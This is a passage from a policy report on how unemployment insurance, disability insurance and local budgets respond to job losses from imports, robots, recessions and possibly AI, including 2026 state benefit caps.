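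Firms that adopted robots employed about 4 percent more people than similar firms that did not, while employment fell at competing firms. Di Giacomo and Lerch also report that European job losses occurred at firms that had not adopted robots and became less competitive. A worker can therefore lose a job to automation even if his employer never bought a robot. A program that required proof that the employer had automated would exclude him, just as Trade Adjustment Assistance excluded many people whose jobs depended indirectly on a closed factory.

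In Germany, robots reduced factory employment, but new jobs in business services offset the losses in the affected areas, according to a 2021 study by Dauth and coauthors that Altindag and colleagues summarize. The new jobs would limit the need for benefits if displaced factory workers got them, or if fewer young people had entered manufacturing. They would help less if they went to other people, as happened in many American places after the rise in Chinese imports.

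Some estimates suggest that benefits protected workers much better than the Dutch figure of 13 percent implies. Researchers who studied robots across Europe told FBK Magazine that benefit systems had largely offset the lost income, so robots had almost no effect on inequality between households. Individual workers could still have had large losses that benefits didn't cover, because a household may have a second earner and inequality can stay the same even when some families lose a lot.

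The International Monetary Fund has estimated that UI offsets two-thirds of the effect of robots on wages. That would reduce Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of the fall in wages from 0.42 to 0.14 percent for each extra robot per thousand workers. Because UI pays people who are out of work, it can affect the wages of people with jobs only indirectly. It might, for example, give laid-off workers time to find a better-paid job instead of taking the first one available. The Dutch figure instead measures the share of lost earnings that benefits replaced, so both estimates could be right.

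## What lost jobs did to local government budgets

Displaced workers in the United States get most of their benefits from federal and state programs, but local schools, police and roads depend heavily on local taxes. When a large employer closes, revenue from those taxes falls just as more residents need help. People who never worked there may then lose bus routes or teachers, and replacement rates do not measure that loss.

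### From a closed plant to the city budget

Local governments often lose the employer's own tax payments first. Business taxes supply more than a third of local government revenue, according to *Communities as Stakeholders* (2022), a study of how manufacturers' bankruptcies affect the counties where they are based. Local sales tax revenue falls soon afterwards, as laid-off workers and their neighbors spend less. Cities that tax wages start losing that revenue with the first missed paycheck.

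Revenue from property tax, the largest local tax, falls more slowly. House prices drop because fewer people can afford to buy, but tax bills depend on assessed values, which officials may update only every few years. Officials can also raise the tax rate or put off lowering the assessments. Feler and Senses (2017), in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, cite research that found officials offset about 60 percent of house price changes in these ways. Suppose a $100,000 house with a $1,000 tax bill loses a tenth of its value. With no offset, the bill would fall to $900. With a 60 percent offset, it falls to $960, which is a larger share of the house's value than before.

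Most cities and school districts have to balance their operating budgets, and they generally borrow only for long-lived assets such as buildings. Once a city has spent its reserves, it must raise taxes or cut services. The federal government can run a deficit, and it pays for most of the programs that grow when people stop working.

| Level of government | What costs more after a closure | What brings in less |
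|---|---|---|
| Federal | Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), Medicare, most food aid, at least half of Medicaid | Income and payroll taxes |
| State | Regular unemployment insurance (UI), the rest of Medicaid | Sales and income taxes |
| Local | Policing, schools, housing and welfare services | Property taxes, local sales taxes, some wage taxes |

When a factory closes and a worker goes onto SSDI, the federal government pays his benefits, but his city still loses the taxes that his old wage supported. The federal government also gets the savings when disability and Medicare costs fall. Altindag and colleagues estimate that robots reduce those costs by $3.4 billion a year, none of which goes to the towns where the robots are.

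State aid could replace some of the lost local revenue. Local governments get about 39 percent of their revenue from other governments, mostly from their state. But the formulas for this aid usually depend on population and on poverty rates from census years, so a plant closure does not automatically bring more money. Some of the aid is also reserved for specific purposes, such as highways.

### What imports from China did to local services

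Feler and Senses measured each step of this chain from 1990 to 2007, using the same import exposure measure and 722 commuting zones as Autor and colleagues. They added up the budgets of every city, county, school district and transit authority in each zone, so a family's move from a city to its suburbs would not count as a loss.

Feler and Senses report in a working paper that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered the typical house value by 5.4 percent, or about $7,660, and rents by 2.5 percent. The number of workplaces with 500 or more employees fell by 2.9 percent, and the number with 50 to 499 by 1.9 percent. There was no clear change in the number of smaller workplaces.

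Total local revenue per resident fell by 1.9 percent, and revenue that localities raised themselves fell by 2.9 percent. Some of that drop came from utilities, government liquor stores and employee pension funds, and Feler and Senses treat those figures with caution because pension fund income depends on financial markets. Local tax revenue fell by 1.7 percent. Property tax provides about 80 percent of local tax revenue but accounted for only about half of the loss. Sales, income and vehicle taxes accounted for most of the other half, so they fell by a much larger percentage than property tax did.

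These declines are all relative to less exposed places. Nationally, local revenue per resident rose from $2,567 in 1990 to $3,871 in 2007, after adjusting for inflation. Budgets in exposed zones mostly grew more slowly, which is easier for a city to manage than a cut.

Local government spending fell by nearly 1 percent, or $44 per resident. Local governments cut public welfare by 7.7 percent, public housing by 6.8 percent and public transport by 2.4 percent, which poorer residents use most. Education spending fell by only 0.9 percent, but because schools take up about 45 percent of local budgets, that cut comes to about $16 per resident at 2007 spending levels, more than a third of the total reduction.

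In the example zone of 156,000 residents from the section on Chinese imports, local governments would spend about $6.9 million less each year. Residents would receive about $9 million more in transfer payments. They would also pay less in local taxes, which would offset part of the lost spending. But families who relied on the bus or public housing would lose more than they saved in tax.

Police and fire budgets did not change, although unemployment and poverty rose. Property crime increased by 3.5 percent, and violent crime did not change significantly. The study cannot show whether more police would have prevented the increase.

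Schools had about 0.2 more students per teacher for each $1,000 of imports. The national average in 2007 was 14.2 students per teacher. Spending cuts may be only part of the reason for the increase, since other research that Feler and Senses cite found that fewer teenagers dropped out of high school in places exposed to imports, probably because the jobs they would have taken were gone.

These effects are for $1,000 of exposure, and some places had far more. Between 2000 and 2007, imports per worker grew by an average of $4,310 in the most exposed quarter of zones and $243 in the least exposed quarter. If the effects grow in proportion to exposure, education spending per resident would have ended up about 3.7 percent lower in the most exposed quarter than in the least exposed, with almost one more student per teacher. By comparison, *Do School Spending Cuts Matter?* (Jackson, Wigger and Xiong,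 2018) reports that spending per pupil fell by about 7 percent nationally in the Great Recession. That cut coincided with the end of decades of growth in test scores and college attendance.

Feler and Senses used data from the 1980s to check whether exposed places were already in financial decline before the imports arrived. They found that local spending had, if anything, been growing faster in the zones that later faced the most competition. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"*, reworked the data and found that the results generally held. They also found that much of the spending cut fell on fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, and that exposed governments ran down their cash and investments, both of which protect current services but leave less for later ones.

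The budget estimates depend on the same disputed measure of import exposure as the 2013 study, so they may be too large for the same reasons.

### When the whole state is in trouble

On average, state and federal aid did not change in the zones that lost jobs to imports, but the effect differed between states. Feler and Senses separated each zone's own exposure to imports from exposure in the rest of its state. A zone's own exposure reduced the revenue it raised itself, while exposure elsewhere in the state substantially reduced the aid it received. Highly exposed zones tended to be in states where other zones were also highly exposed, so many lost both kinds of revenue.

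The effects of robots seem to have followed this pattern. Spreen, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Industrial automation and local public goods*, found that revenue and spending per resident fell significantly in state and local governments with more exposure to automation. The spending cuts fell mainly on elementary and high schools, mostly because the states provided less money. Test scores also fell, although the cuts may not be the only cause, since a parent's job loss can affect a child's schoolwork.

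Both studies found that lost industrial jobs led to weaker public services, but the shortfall arose at different levels of government. With Chinese imports, localities collected less tax while average state aid held steady, and welfare and housing had the largest percentage cuts. With automation, state support for schools fell. Geography likely explains the difference. Chinese imports affected factories in many states, while robots were concentrated in a few car-making states, whose governments lost revenue from many towns at once and had less to share with each. The automation study also covered state governments, so it could detect cuts that a study of local budgets would partly miss.

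The federal government could replace lost state aid, but it normally provides only about 9 percent of the money for elementary and high schools. The Economic Report of the President (2025) calls federal money critical to stabilizing school spending during recessions. Congress provides this help through special legislation, as it does longer UI benefits. It is less likely to act when a few states slowly lose factory jobs than in a recession.

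### What investors charged for the risk

Cities borrow by selling municipal bonds, and investors who doubt that a city can repay demand a higher yield. Ochoa and Rapp (2025), in *Navigating Structural Change*, studied this in coal-mining counties. New drilling methods made natural gas cheap in the 2000s, and power plants switched to it from coal. Because the switch had little to do with conditions in any one mining county, the economists could use changes in power plants' coal purchases to estimate how losing mining affected local finances.

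A loss of roughly 300 coal jobs in a year raised local government debt by 14 percent. It also raised the yield on new bonds by 0.08 percentage points, or $8,000 a year on a $10 million bond. Mainly because of the added debt, interest payments rose by nearly 1 percentage point of revenue, leaving less money for services.

The increase in yields was three times as large for long-term bonds, which suggests that investors expected coal to keep declining. It did, although the government's five-year forecasts before 2020 had repeatedly predicted modest growth in coal production. Counties with many other kinds of employers had much smaller increases in both debt and yields.

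Corporate bankruptcies had a similar effect on yields. *Communities as Stakeholders* examined 128 bankruptcies of listed manufacturers between 2006 and 2016 and compared each company's home county with a similar one elsewhere. Yields rose by about 10 basis points more in the home counties. The increase came from revenue bonds, which a city repays with the income from a particular project, such as a water system. General obligation bonds, which draw on all of a county's taxes, were unaffected. The typical company had only 167 employees, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when a town loses its main factory.

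The two studies differ on whether places borrow more after losing jobs. Debt grew in the coal counties, but counties where a manufacturer went bankrupt increased their new borrowing less than the matched counties did. Wang and colleagues found that localities spent less on fixed assets, which is closer to the second result.

State and local governments as a whole have room to borrow more. Their debt fell from 20 percent of GDP in 2009 to less than 12 percent, close to a 50-year low, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Investment Strategy in China and America* (2026). More borrowing could fund repairs to roads and schools after an employer closes, though most places could not use it to pay teachers for long.

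### How much the rest of the country pays

The federal budget automatically moves money between regions. Federal tax rates and most benefit rules are the same everywhere, so when a region loses jobs, its residents pay less in federal taxes and receive more in federal benefits. Taxpayers in regions that are doing well cover the difference, or the government borrows the money and future taxpayers repay it. Economists sometimes call this implicit insurance.

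Estimates of how much government transfers offset lost wages depend on which payments they include. Feler and Senses compare a $549 fall in wages per working-age adult with a $17 increase in transfer income, or about 3 percent of the loss. Those figures come from household income data, which leave out most of what Medicare and Medicaid pay to doctors and hospitals. In the broader government accounts used in the section on Chinese imports, the increase in transfers equals about a sixth of lost wages, with a plausible range of 6 to 27 percent.

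Neither figure counts the fall in federal taxes. A single worker who earns $50,000 pays roughly 15 percent of it in federal income tax and his own share of payroll tax. If he loses the whole wage, that 15 percent was never his to spend. Adding the two parts gives a rough estimate:

share of lost wages offset = about 15 percent (lower federal taxes) + about 16.5 percent (higher transfers) = about 32 percent, or a third

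In the example zone, which loses $55 million a year in wages, residents would pay about $8 million less in federal taxes and receive $9 million more in transfers, leaving them $38 million worse off. Taxes and transfers would therefore offset about a third of the lost wages, though the uncertainty about transfers alone means the share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to two-fifths. Other regions cover slightly less than a third, because states pay for regular UI and part of Medicaid. Families with children also pay less federal income tax than a single worker does, so their taxes have less room to fall.

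Almost all of this money goes to households rather than city governments. A retired machinist who spends his Social Security check at a local store may add a little to sales tax revenue, but the Medicare payment for his hospital stay adds nothing directly to the school budget. A region can therefore receive a large net payment from the rest of the country and still have to lay off teachers. The arrangement also depends on other regions doing well, as state aid does. If jobs disappear everywhere at once, no region can subsidize the others, although the federal government can still borrow.

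### Cities that depend on office work

Most of this evidence comes from manufacturing and coal-mining areas. A city full of banks, law firms and software companies would lose revenue through other taxes and with different timing. There is little direct evidence yet on what AI job losses would do to such a city, so the amounts below are illustrations.

Property tax would depend more on office buildings. If offices make up a fifth of a city's taxable property and lose a quarter of their value, the tax base shrinks by 5 percent, even if no house loses value. That is close to the 5.4 percent fall in house values from $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker. The loss would come slowly, because companies often sign long leases and give up space only when those leases end. Remote work has already left many downtown offices partly empty, so some cities would start with a weaker tax base.

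When workers commute, their job losses can affect the budgets of more than one local government. Factory workers often live in the same county as the plant, but office workers may live in a suburb and work downtown. If those office workers lose their jobs, the city loses their lunch purchases and train fares, and their wage taxes if it taxes commuters. The suburb has to deal with falling house prices and any new demand for services. A state program that sends aid to places with high unemployment would help the suburb but might give the city nothing.

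Income taxes make a city more dependent on a small number of high earners. With a flat 3 percent tax, a city loses $1,500 a year when a $50,000 job disappears and $6,000 when a $200,000 job does. A graduated tax would widen the gap. Employers usually withhold these taxes from each paycheck, so the loss appears almost immediately. The import study gives some support for this concern, because sales, income and vehicle taxes reacted more strongly than property tax even in manufacturing areas.

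Agrawal and Fox (2026), in *The Smarter State?*, argue that AI moves income from workers to owners of capital and pushes state and local tax bases toward consumption. A state that taxes dividends and capital gains could recover some of the lost wage tax if the owners live there, but a city that taxes only wages could not. Sales taxes fall mostly on goods and often exempt digital services, so if a company replaces ten clerks with a software subscription, the state may lose the tax on their wages and collect nothing on the subscription.

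Agrawal and Fox also expect AI to make governments cheaper to run, especially by helping them collect taxes and plan budgets. But they note that the savings depend heavily on labor-intensive services such as schools, the biggest item in local budgets. Larger governments would probably gain more because they have more data.

If highly paid office workers lost their jobs, the drop in their federal taxes would offset more of their region's lost income than it would for lower-paid workers, while UI and SSDI would replace less of it. A single person who earns $200,000 pays about a quarter of it in federal income and payroll taxes, compared with 15 percent for someone who earns $50,000.

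Bond prices offer early and so far inconsistent evidence of how investors judge these cities. Ahern (2026), in *Industrial Concentration, Property Values, and Municipal Bond Spreads*, studied 1,177 American cities from 2005 to 2022 and found that those dependent on a few industries paid more to borrow. The extra cost was larger where the main industries were associated with low property values and smaller where property was expensive. Ahern's model suggests that companies in the same industry benefit from being near each other, and that these benefits hide part of the risk of depending on a few industries. If AI reduced the value of having thousands of analysts or programmers in one place, investors might start charging for that risk.

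Studies of local investment in AI conflict as well. Earlier American research linked it to lower municipal bond yields. The OECD paper *Artificial intelligence and local debt* found that yields in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Spain and Sweden rose as AI jobs became a larger share of local job postings. Both results come from places that were hiring people to work on AI, so they don't show what happens to borrowing costs when AI replaces a city's office workers.

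## The Great Recession and the pandemic: how fast support can grow

The Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 and the COVID-19 pandemic each put millions of people out of work at about the same time, with losses in every state, whereas imports, mine closures and robots removed jobs over many years, mostly in particular regions. Both episodes show how quickly unemployment insurance (UI) and Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) can expand, and what goes wrong when states suddenly have to pay many more people than usual. They reveal little about how long displaced workers need help, because automation caused neither and most of the lost jobs eventually came back.

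### How benefits reached 99 weeks

The Great Recession began in December 2007, and Congress first lengthened benefits on June 30, 2008, when it created Emergency Unemployment Compensation, a temporary federal program that gave 13 more weeks to people who had used up their state benefits. In November 2008 it raised this to 20 weeks, or 33 in states with unemployment above 6 percent. A year later it raised the limits to 34 and 53 weeks. The permanent Extended Benefits program could add another 20. With the usual 26 weeks from the state, some workers could collect for 99 weeks (Mueller, Rothstein and von Wachter, *Unemployment Insurance and Disability Insurance in the Great Recession*, 2016).

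At $481 a week, the 52-year-old in the earlier example could have drawn about $47,600 instead of $12,500. That is close to the $50,000 that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered under its 2002 rules, and he would not have had to show that he had lost his job because of imports.

The help came late, with the 53-week limit taking effect in November 2009, a month after unemployment had peaked at 10 percent. Isaacs and Whittaker (2020), in *Comparing the Congressional Response to the Great Recession and the COVID-19-Related Recession*, count 12 laws that created, changed or extended the temporary UI measures. The emergency program expired several times in 2010, once for seven weeks, while Congress argued over renewing it. Congress later paid people for the weeks they had missed, but few people who have been out of work for a year have enough savings to wait.

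Extended Benefits needed fewer votes because they start automatically. Six states were paying them by January 2009 and 27 by May. From February 2009 the federal government temporarily paid nearly all of the cost instead of the usual half. But the program required unemployment to be rising, so payments ended early. By July 2012 only Idaho was still paying Extended Benefits, although national unemployment remained above 8 percent. The emergency program ended in December 2013.

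### State debts and shorter benefits

Regular state benefits cost $31.4 billion in fiscal 2007 and $75.3 billion in fiscal 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service, 36 states emptied their UI accounts and borrowed from the federal government. They owed $40.2 billion at the end of 2010. Congress waived the interest until then but did not forgive the loans. By October 2019 every state had repaid its loans, and only the Virgin Islands still owed money.

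Many states reduced their costs by paying benefits for fewer weeks. Since the 1960s every state had offered at least 26 weeks. In 2011 six states passed laws to offer fewer, and others followed. By the end of 2019 nine states had shorter limits in force, and Alabama's took effect on January 1, 2020.

After earlier recessions, states had usually cut the weekly payment instead. This time, under a federal rule, a state that lowered its weekly benefits would lose the emergency federal weeks. The rule did not limit cuts to the number of weeks of state benefits, so states cut those. North Carolina cut both the weekly payment and the number of weeks in 2013, and its unemployed residents lost their emergency benefits six months before those in other states.

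Several of the new laws tie the limit to the state's unemployment rate. Florida pays for 12 weeks when the rate is 5 percent or less and adds a week for each half point above that, up to 23 weeks. This saves money in good years and gives more help in a recession. But a worker whose employer closes while the rest of the state is doing well gets the shortest benefit, however hard it is to find similar work nearby. If a state paid him half his wage for 12 weeks, the 52-year-old would collect about $5,800.

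### Disability insurance in the Great Recession

SSDI grew without any new law. In *The effect of economic conditions on the disability insurance program*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2021) followed every application filed between 2006 and 2012 through its appeals. Unemployment rose at different times and by different amounts across the states, so they could estimate how much applications increased when unemployment rose.

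The recession led an estimated 1.4 million people to apply for Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) between 2008 and 2012. About 72 percent of them, nearly a million people, would not otherwise have applied, and the rest applied a few months sooner than they would have. The government approved 41.8 percent of the extra applications, compared with 54 percent of all applications. These approvals added more than 400,000 people to the rolls, or 8.9 percent of everyone who joined SSDI in those years.

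Most of the extra applicants had moderate health problems. Only 9 percent had a condition severe enough to qualify automatically. Another 33 percent had a less severe condition but qualified because they had no skills they could use in a job they could still do. The government turned down the remaining 58 percent. The average new recipient was 53, almost the age of the man in the example, and could expect to collect benefits for 13 years.

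In present value, the added benefits will cost $55.7 billion, or $97.4 billion including Medicare, which is roughly $240,000 for each extra recipient. Processing the extra claims cost another $3 billion, partly because examiners and judges often had to review the same case two or three times.

American employers cut about 8.7 million jobs between the start of the recession and early 2010, so the recession added roughly one SSDI recipient for every 20 jobs lost. The estimate for Chinese imports was one for every ten, though it is rough and uses a different measure of job loss. A lower rate in the recession would make sense because many laid-off workers could expect their industry to hire again. Black and colleagues had found in Appalachia that temporary slumps led to far fewer disability claims than lasting ones.

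The recession does not explain all of the growth in applications. Social Security introduced an online application in 2009. Abt Global (2024) compared counties with better and worse internet access and estimated that the online application accounted for 15 percent of the increase between 2008 and 2011. Application rates began to fall in 2010, while unemployment was still high.

### Whether people moved to disability when UI ran out

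If people apply for SSDI because their unemployment benefits have ended, longer UI could partly pay for itself. Mueller and colleagues put the lifetime cost of one SSDI award at about $300,000 and the cost of a week of UI at about $300. In their simple model, a worker with a health problem looks for a job while UI lasts and applies for SSDI when it ends. Doubling UI from 26 to 52 weeks in this model would reduce SSDI applications by about a quarter, because some workers would find jobs in the extra time.

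The actual data showed almost no effect of running out of UI on disability applications. Because Congress and the states changed the limits on how long UI lasts so often, people laid off at about the same time ran out at very different dates. Mueller and colleagues estimated how many people ran out in each state and month and compared those numbers with disability applications. In the first half of 2009, the new extensions cut the number of people running out of UI to less than half its usual level, yet SSDI applications rose by about 20 percent. Across states, the results rule out a rise in applications of more than 0.5 percent when the number of people running out of UI doubles.

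The economists also calculated that, to pay for itself, a four-week UI extension would have to prevent 67 disability applications for every 1,000 people about to run out of benefits. Their main estimates put the number prevented at one at most.

No agency records how many people use up all their benefits, so the study had to simulate the number. Nationally, the simulation explained only 9 percent of the monthly variation in a second estimate based on state payment records. Errors in the simulated number tend to make an effect look smaller than it is. A separate analysis avoided this problem by comparing the weeks just before and after each extension. Applications fell by about 2.5 percent after extensions in general, but they did not fall after the extensions that were easiest to interpret.

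Household surveys suggest why the link is so weak. Only 28 percent of new SSDI recipients had worked or looked for work in the previous calendar year, and 61 percent already had a disability that limited their work. Of those who had been in the labor force, only 4 percent had received UI that year. Surveys miss some UI income, but the two programs clearly serve mostly different people.

This is compatible with the finding that the recession caused nearly a million extra applications, because those applicants were a small part of the total. Many may have had unstable jobs that did not qualify them for UI, or may have gone straight to SSDI. The study is less informative about displaced workers with long careers, who usually qualify for UI, because they are too small a share of SSDI applicants to influence its results much.

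The speed of the appeals process affected how many people joined SSDI. More than half of the awards that the recession caused came on appeal, and some hearing offices decide cases much faster than others. *Disability Insurance in the Great Recession* (Kearney, Price and Wilson, 2021) compared neighboring ZIP codes served by different hearing offices. Enrollment grew more where the office was faster, mainly in places where the recession was severe, and the gap was still there in 2015. Faster appeals had no clear effect on overall employment, though there was limited evidence that they slowed the recovery in hard-hit ZIP codes where many people had been on SSDI before the recession. A backlog can therefore hold down the growth of SSDI as effectively as a stricter medical test, but it makes applicants wait, including those who are too ill to work.

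### The expansion of 2020

Unemployment took nearly two years to rise from 5 to 10 percent in the Great Recession. In 2020 it rose from 3.5 percent in February to 14.7 percent in April. About 6 million people filed new UI claims in a single week. By June, states were reporting more than 30 million continuing claims under all programs, compared with a peak of about 12 million in the earlier recession. The 2020 count overstates the number of claimants, because states counted some people more than once when paying them for several past weeks at once.

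Congress acted much faster than in 2008. On March 27, 2020, it passed the CARES Act, which added $600 a week to every UI payment through July, compared with $25 in the Great Recession. The act also gave 13 more weeks of benefits to people who had used up theirs. A new program, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, paid up to 39 weeks of benefits to self-employed people, gig workers and others whom regular UI does not cover. Congress later extended all three measures until September 2021, with the supplement reduced to $300.

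UI programs paid about $900 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The federal government paid for all the new programs. State debts at the end of fiscal 2020 were smaller than in 2010, although far more people had claimed benefits.

Many lawmakers wanted to replace each worker's full wage, but Labor Department officials warned that several states' decades-old UI computer systems could not calculate a different supplement for each person. Congress therefore chose a flat $600 a week for everyone, which filled the gap between the average worker's weekly wage of about $970 and the average benefit of about $370.

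Few people are average, however. The table applies the $600 to workers at different wages, using the state ceilings for 2026.

| Former weekly wage | UI alone | UI plus $600 | Share of wage replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $250 | $850 | 170 percent |
| $962 (the 52-year-old) | $481 | $1,081 | 112 percent |
| $2,000, in Massachusetts | $1,000 | $1,600 | 80 percent |
| $2,000, in Mississippi | $235 | $835 | 42 percent |

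The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that 76 percent of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned. A flat supplement helps well-paid workers least, and their regular benefits already replace the smallest share of their wages.

### Delays and fraud

Federal grants for running UI largely follow the number of claims, so after ten years of falling unemployment, states entered the pandemic with small staffs. Congress gave them up to $1 billion in emergency grants, but they had to train new employees and build a program for the self-employed while claims surged. In June 2020 only about half of new claimants on regular UI got their first payment within three weeks, and some people waited months. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, which recommends UI as the main response to AI job losses, concedes that the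 system "sagged" in the pandemic and still needs repair.

States also lost an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion to fraud, or 11 to 15 percent of all UI benefits paid during the pandemic, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The office attributes the higher risk of fraud to the huge demand for benefits and the pressure to pay quickly. By May 2023, states had recovered $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments, about 1 percent of the estimated total, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023).

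The true figure is uncertain. GAO based its estimate on a sample of payments and a statistical model, and the Labor Department replied that the result was probably too high. States had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments. Official estimates have also risen. RealClearPolicy (2023) notes that GAO's figure was over $60 billion in December 2022, and that the Labor Department's inspector general put the likely loss at over $76 billion two months later.

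The program for the self-employed was the easiest to cheat. When a laid-off employee files for UI, the state can check the claim against the employer's wage records. Freelancers have no such records, and in its first months the program let people certify their own eligibility. *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud* (Weidinger 2026) cites the Labor Department's finding that 36 percent of the program's payments were improper, and argues that the real losses were greater. Improper payments include honest mistakes and underpayments as well as fraud. By comparison, the overpayment rate in regular UI ranged from 9 to 13 percent between 2004 and 2018.

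Freelance translators and illustrators could lose work to AI, and regular UI still doesn't cover them. A new emergency program could cover them within weeks, as in 2020, but without better income records it would probably have the same problem with fraud. Fraud has also made UI harder to defend politically. In June 2026 the Trump administration threatened to withhold federal money from states until they did more to prevent it (Viviani, 2026, *Trump administration warns governors to crack down on unemployment insurance*).

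### Effects on poverty and on work

Despite the delays and theft, the money kept many families out of poverty. The Census Bureau's broader measure of poverty, which counts taxes and non-cash benefits, fell from 11.8 percent in 2019 to 9.1 percent in 2020, even though millions had lost their jobs. The bureau estimates that UI kept 5.5 million people above the poverty line that year, and that stimulus checks, which went to most households whether or not anyone had lost a job, kept about twice as many above it.

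Benefits exceeded many people's wages, but ending them early moved relatively few recipients into work. In the summer of 2021, about half the states ended some or all of the federal programs early. The economist Kyle Coombs and coauthors used bank records to compare people on UI in those states with similar people in states that kept the programs. By early August, the cutoff had reduced the share receiving UI by 35 percentage points and raised the share with jobs by 4.4 points, so about one in eight of those who lost benefits had found work because of it. Average benefits fell by $278 a week, while average earnings rose by $14.

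The study covered only the first weeks after benefits ended, so more people may have found jobs later. But employers were hiring quickly that summer. If the jobs had disappeared, ending benefits would presumably have moved even fewer people into work.

SSDI did not grow this time. Applications fell in 2020 and again in 2021. Social Security had closed its local offices to most visitors, which made it harder to apply, but UI was also unusually generous and many employers soon called their workers back.

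### Short-time work in Germany

Germany kept many workers in their jobs by replacing part of their lost pay. Under its short-time work program, Kurzarbeit, an employer that runs short of orders cuts its employees' hours instead of laying some of them off. The employer pays for the hours they work, and the federal employment agency pays 60 percent of the take-home pay they lose, or 67 percent if they have children. If a childless worker's take-home pay drops from 2,000 to 1,200 euros a month, the agency adds 480 euros, which brings him to 84 percent of his usual income. When orders return, the employer does not have to find and train a replacement.

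In 2009, about 1.1 million Germans were on short-time work in an average month, with a peak of 1.4 million in May. In April 2020 the number reached about 6 million, nearly a fifth of employees covered by social insurance. The government also raised the payment for people who stayed on the program longer, to as much as 80 percent, or 87 percent for parents.

Germany's economy shrank by more than 5 percent in 2009, but its registered unemployment rate rose only from 7.8 to 8.1 percent. Short-time work is part of the reason. German firms also let employees use up overtime they had saved in earlier years, and some kept skilled staff because they feared they could not replace them later. Short-time work saved fewer jobs than it had participants, since employers would have kept some of those workers anyway.

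Many American states have a similar program, called work sharing or short-time compensation, in which employees draw part of their UI benefit for the hours they lose. Isaacs and Whittaker report that the CARES Act offered to pay the full cost through December 2020 in states that had a program and half the cost in states that started one, for up to 26 weeks per worker. But at most a few hundred thousand people used work sharing at once. Some states had no program, and employers elsewhere had to submit a plan for approval while trying to survive a shutdown. Many instead took forgivable loans from another federal program that also rewarded them for keeping staff.

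Short-time work makes sense when the work is likely to come back. A car plant with no orders in April may need all its welders in October, and the subsidy covers the months between. If software has taken over most of what a claims clerk does, a recovery in demand will not restore the clerk's hours. The subsidy would delay the layoff, and the clerk would be older when looking for a new job. It could still help for a limited time if a firm cut everyone's hours while it retrained them for other tasks. German law generally requires the loss of work to be temporary, so an employer that has permanently replaced its staff does not qualify.

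Germany has a separate benefit for workers whose jobs are permanently gone. They can move to a transfer company, which employs them for up to a year while they train and look for work, and they receive the same 60 or 67 percent of lost pay. The old employer pays part of the cost. Like TAA, this combines income support with retraining, but it begins before the worker becomes unemployed. It depends on the old employer's contribution, which a bankrupt company may not be able to make.

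## What each program can pay in 2026

The emergency programs of 2020 ended in September 2021, so a worker who loses a job in 2026 can draw only on the permanent ones. Several of these pay less, or pay fewer people, than they did when Chinese imports were closing factories in the 2000s.

### Who gets unemployment insurance

Most unemployed people receive no unemployment insurance (UI). *AI job disruption is here* (Munis 2026) cites Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2022, when nearly 75 percent of unemployed people did not apply for UI and about 55 percent of applicants received it. Together, these figures imply that about 14 percent of all unemployed people received UI, a share known as the recipiency rate. That estimate is probably too low, because surveys miss some UI income. The usual official measure, which divides the number of people claiming UI in a given week by the number unemployed,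 tends to be higher.

Among people who did not apply for UI, 55 percent thought they were ineligible because they had quit, been fired for misconduct, worked too little, held jobs that UI does not cover, or already used up their benefits. Another 17 percent expected to find work soon. About 10 percent did not need the money, disliked the idea of benefits, had not heard of them, or had trouble applying.

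These figures understate displaced workers' access to benefits. The unemployed include new graduates and parents returning to work, who often lack the recent earnings to qualify, while someone laid off after several years in a job normally does qualify. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a former Labor Department official, told Munis that people with more education and higher pay are also much more likely to apply. Laid-off office workers would therefore probably claim benefits more often than the average unemployed person, but their main problem would be how little they received.

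### What a $120,000 worker would get

Each state caps the weekly benefit. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws Effective January 2026* (2026) lists caps from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington, before any extra for dependents. Massachusetts paid up to $1,105, slightly more than the figure used earlier. In 19 states, including California and Florida, the cap was below the $481 that would replace half the pay of the 52-year-old in the earlier example. Virginia is one of the 19, and the new maximum of $478 that the Virginia Employment Commission (2026) announced for claims filed from July 5 is still below $481.

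The caps matter more as pay rises. The table shows what a software worker who earned $120,000 a year ($2,308 a week) and has no dependents could collect in six states under the January rules.

| State | Weekly benefit | Share of her wage replaced | Maximum weeks | Most she could collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $275 | 12 percent | 12 | $3,300 |
| Mississippi | $235 | 10 percent | 26 | $6,110 |
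| California | $450 | 20 percent | 26 | $11,700 |
| Texas | $605 | 26 percent | 26 | $15,730 |
| New York | $869 | 38 percent | 26 | $22,594 |
| Washington | $1,152 | 50 percent | 26 | $29,952 |

Her replacement rate is five times as high in Washington as in Mississippi. Florida pays a little more per week than Mississippi but stops so early that she would get only about half as much in total. If she were out of work for a full year, UI would replace a quarter of her salary in Washington and less than 3 percent in Florida.

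Fourteen states now limit regular unemployment insurance (UI) to fewer than 26 weeks, up from ten at the start of 2020. Arkansas, Florida and North Carolina pay for up to 12 weeks, though the limit in some of these states rises with unemployment. Georgia's formula stops at 14 weeks. Michigan, which had cut its maximum to 20 weeks, has restored it to 26. A later section covers bills in Congress that would expand UI nationally.

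### What the states have saved

The Labor Department judges each state's UI trust fund by comparing it with the cost of past recessions:

solvency multiple = (fund balance ÷ total wages in the state) ÷ (average of benefits ÷ total wages in the three costliest years of the past 20)

The period is longer than 20 years if needed to include three recessions. A state with a multiple of 1 has enough savings to pay about a year of benefits at recession levels, which the U.S. Department of Labor treats as the minimum before a downturn. On January 1, 2026, 18 states met this standard, compared with 31 at the start of 2020, according to the department's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026).

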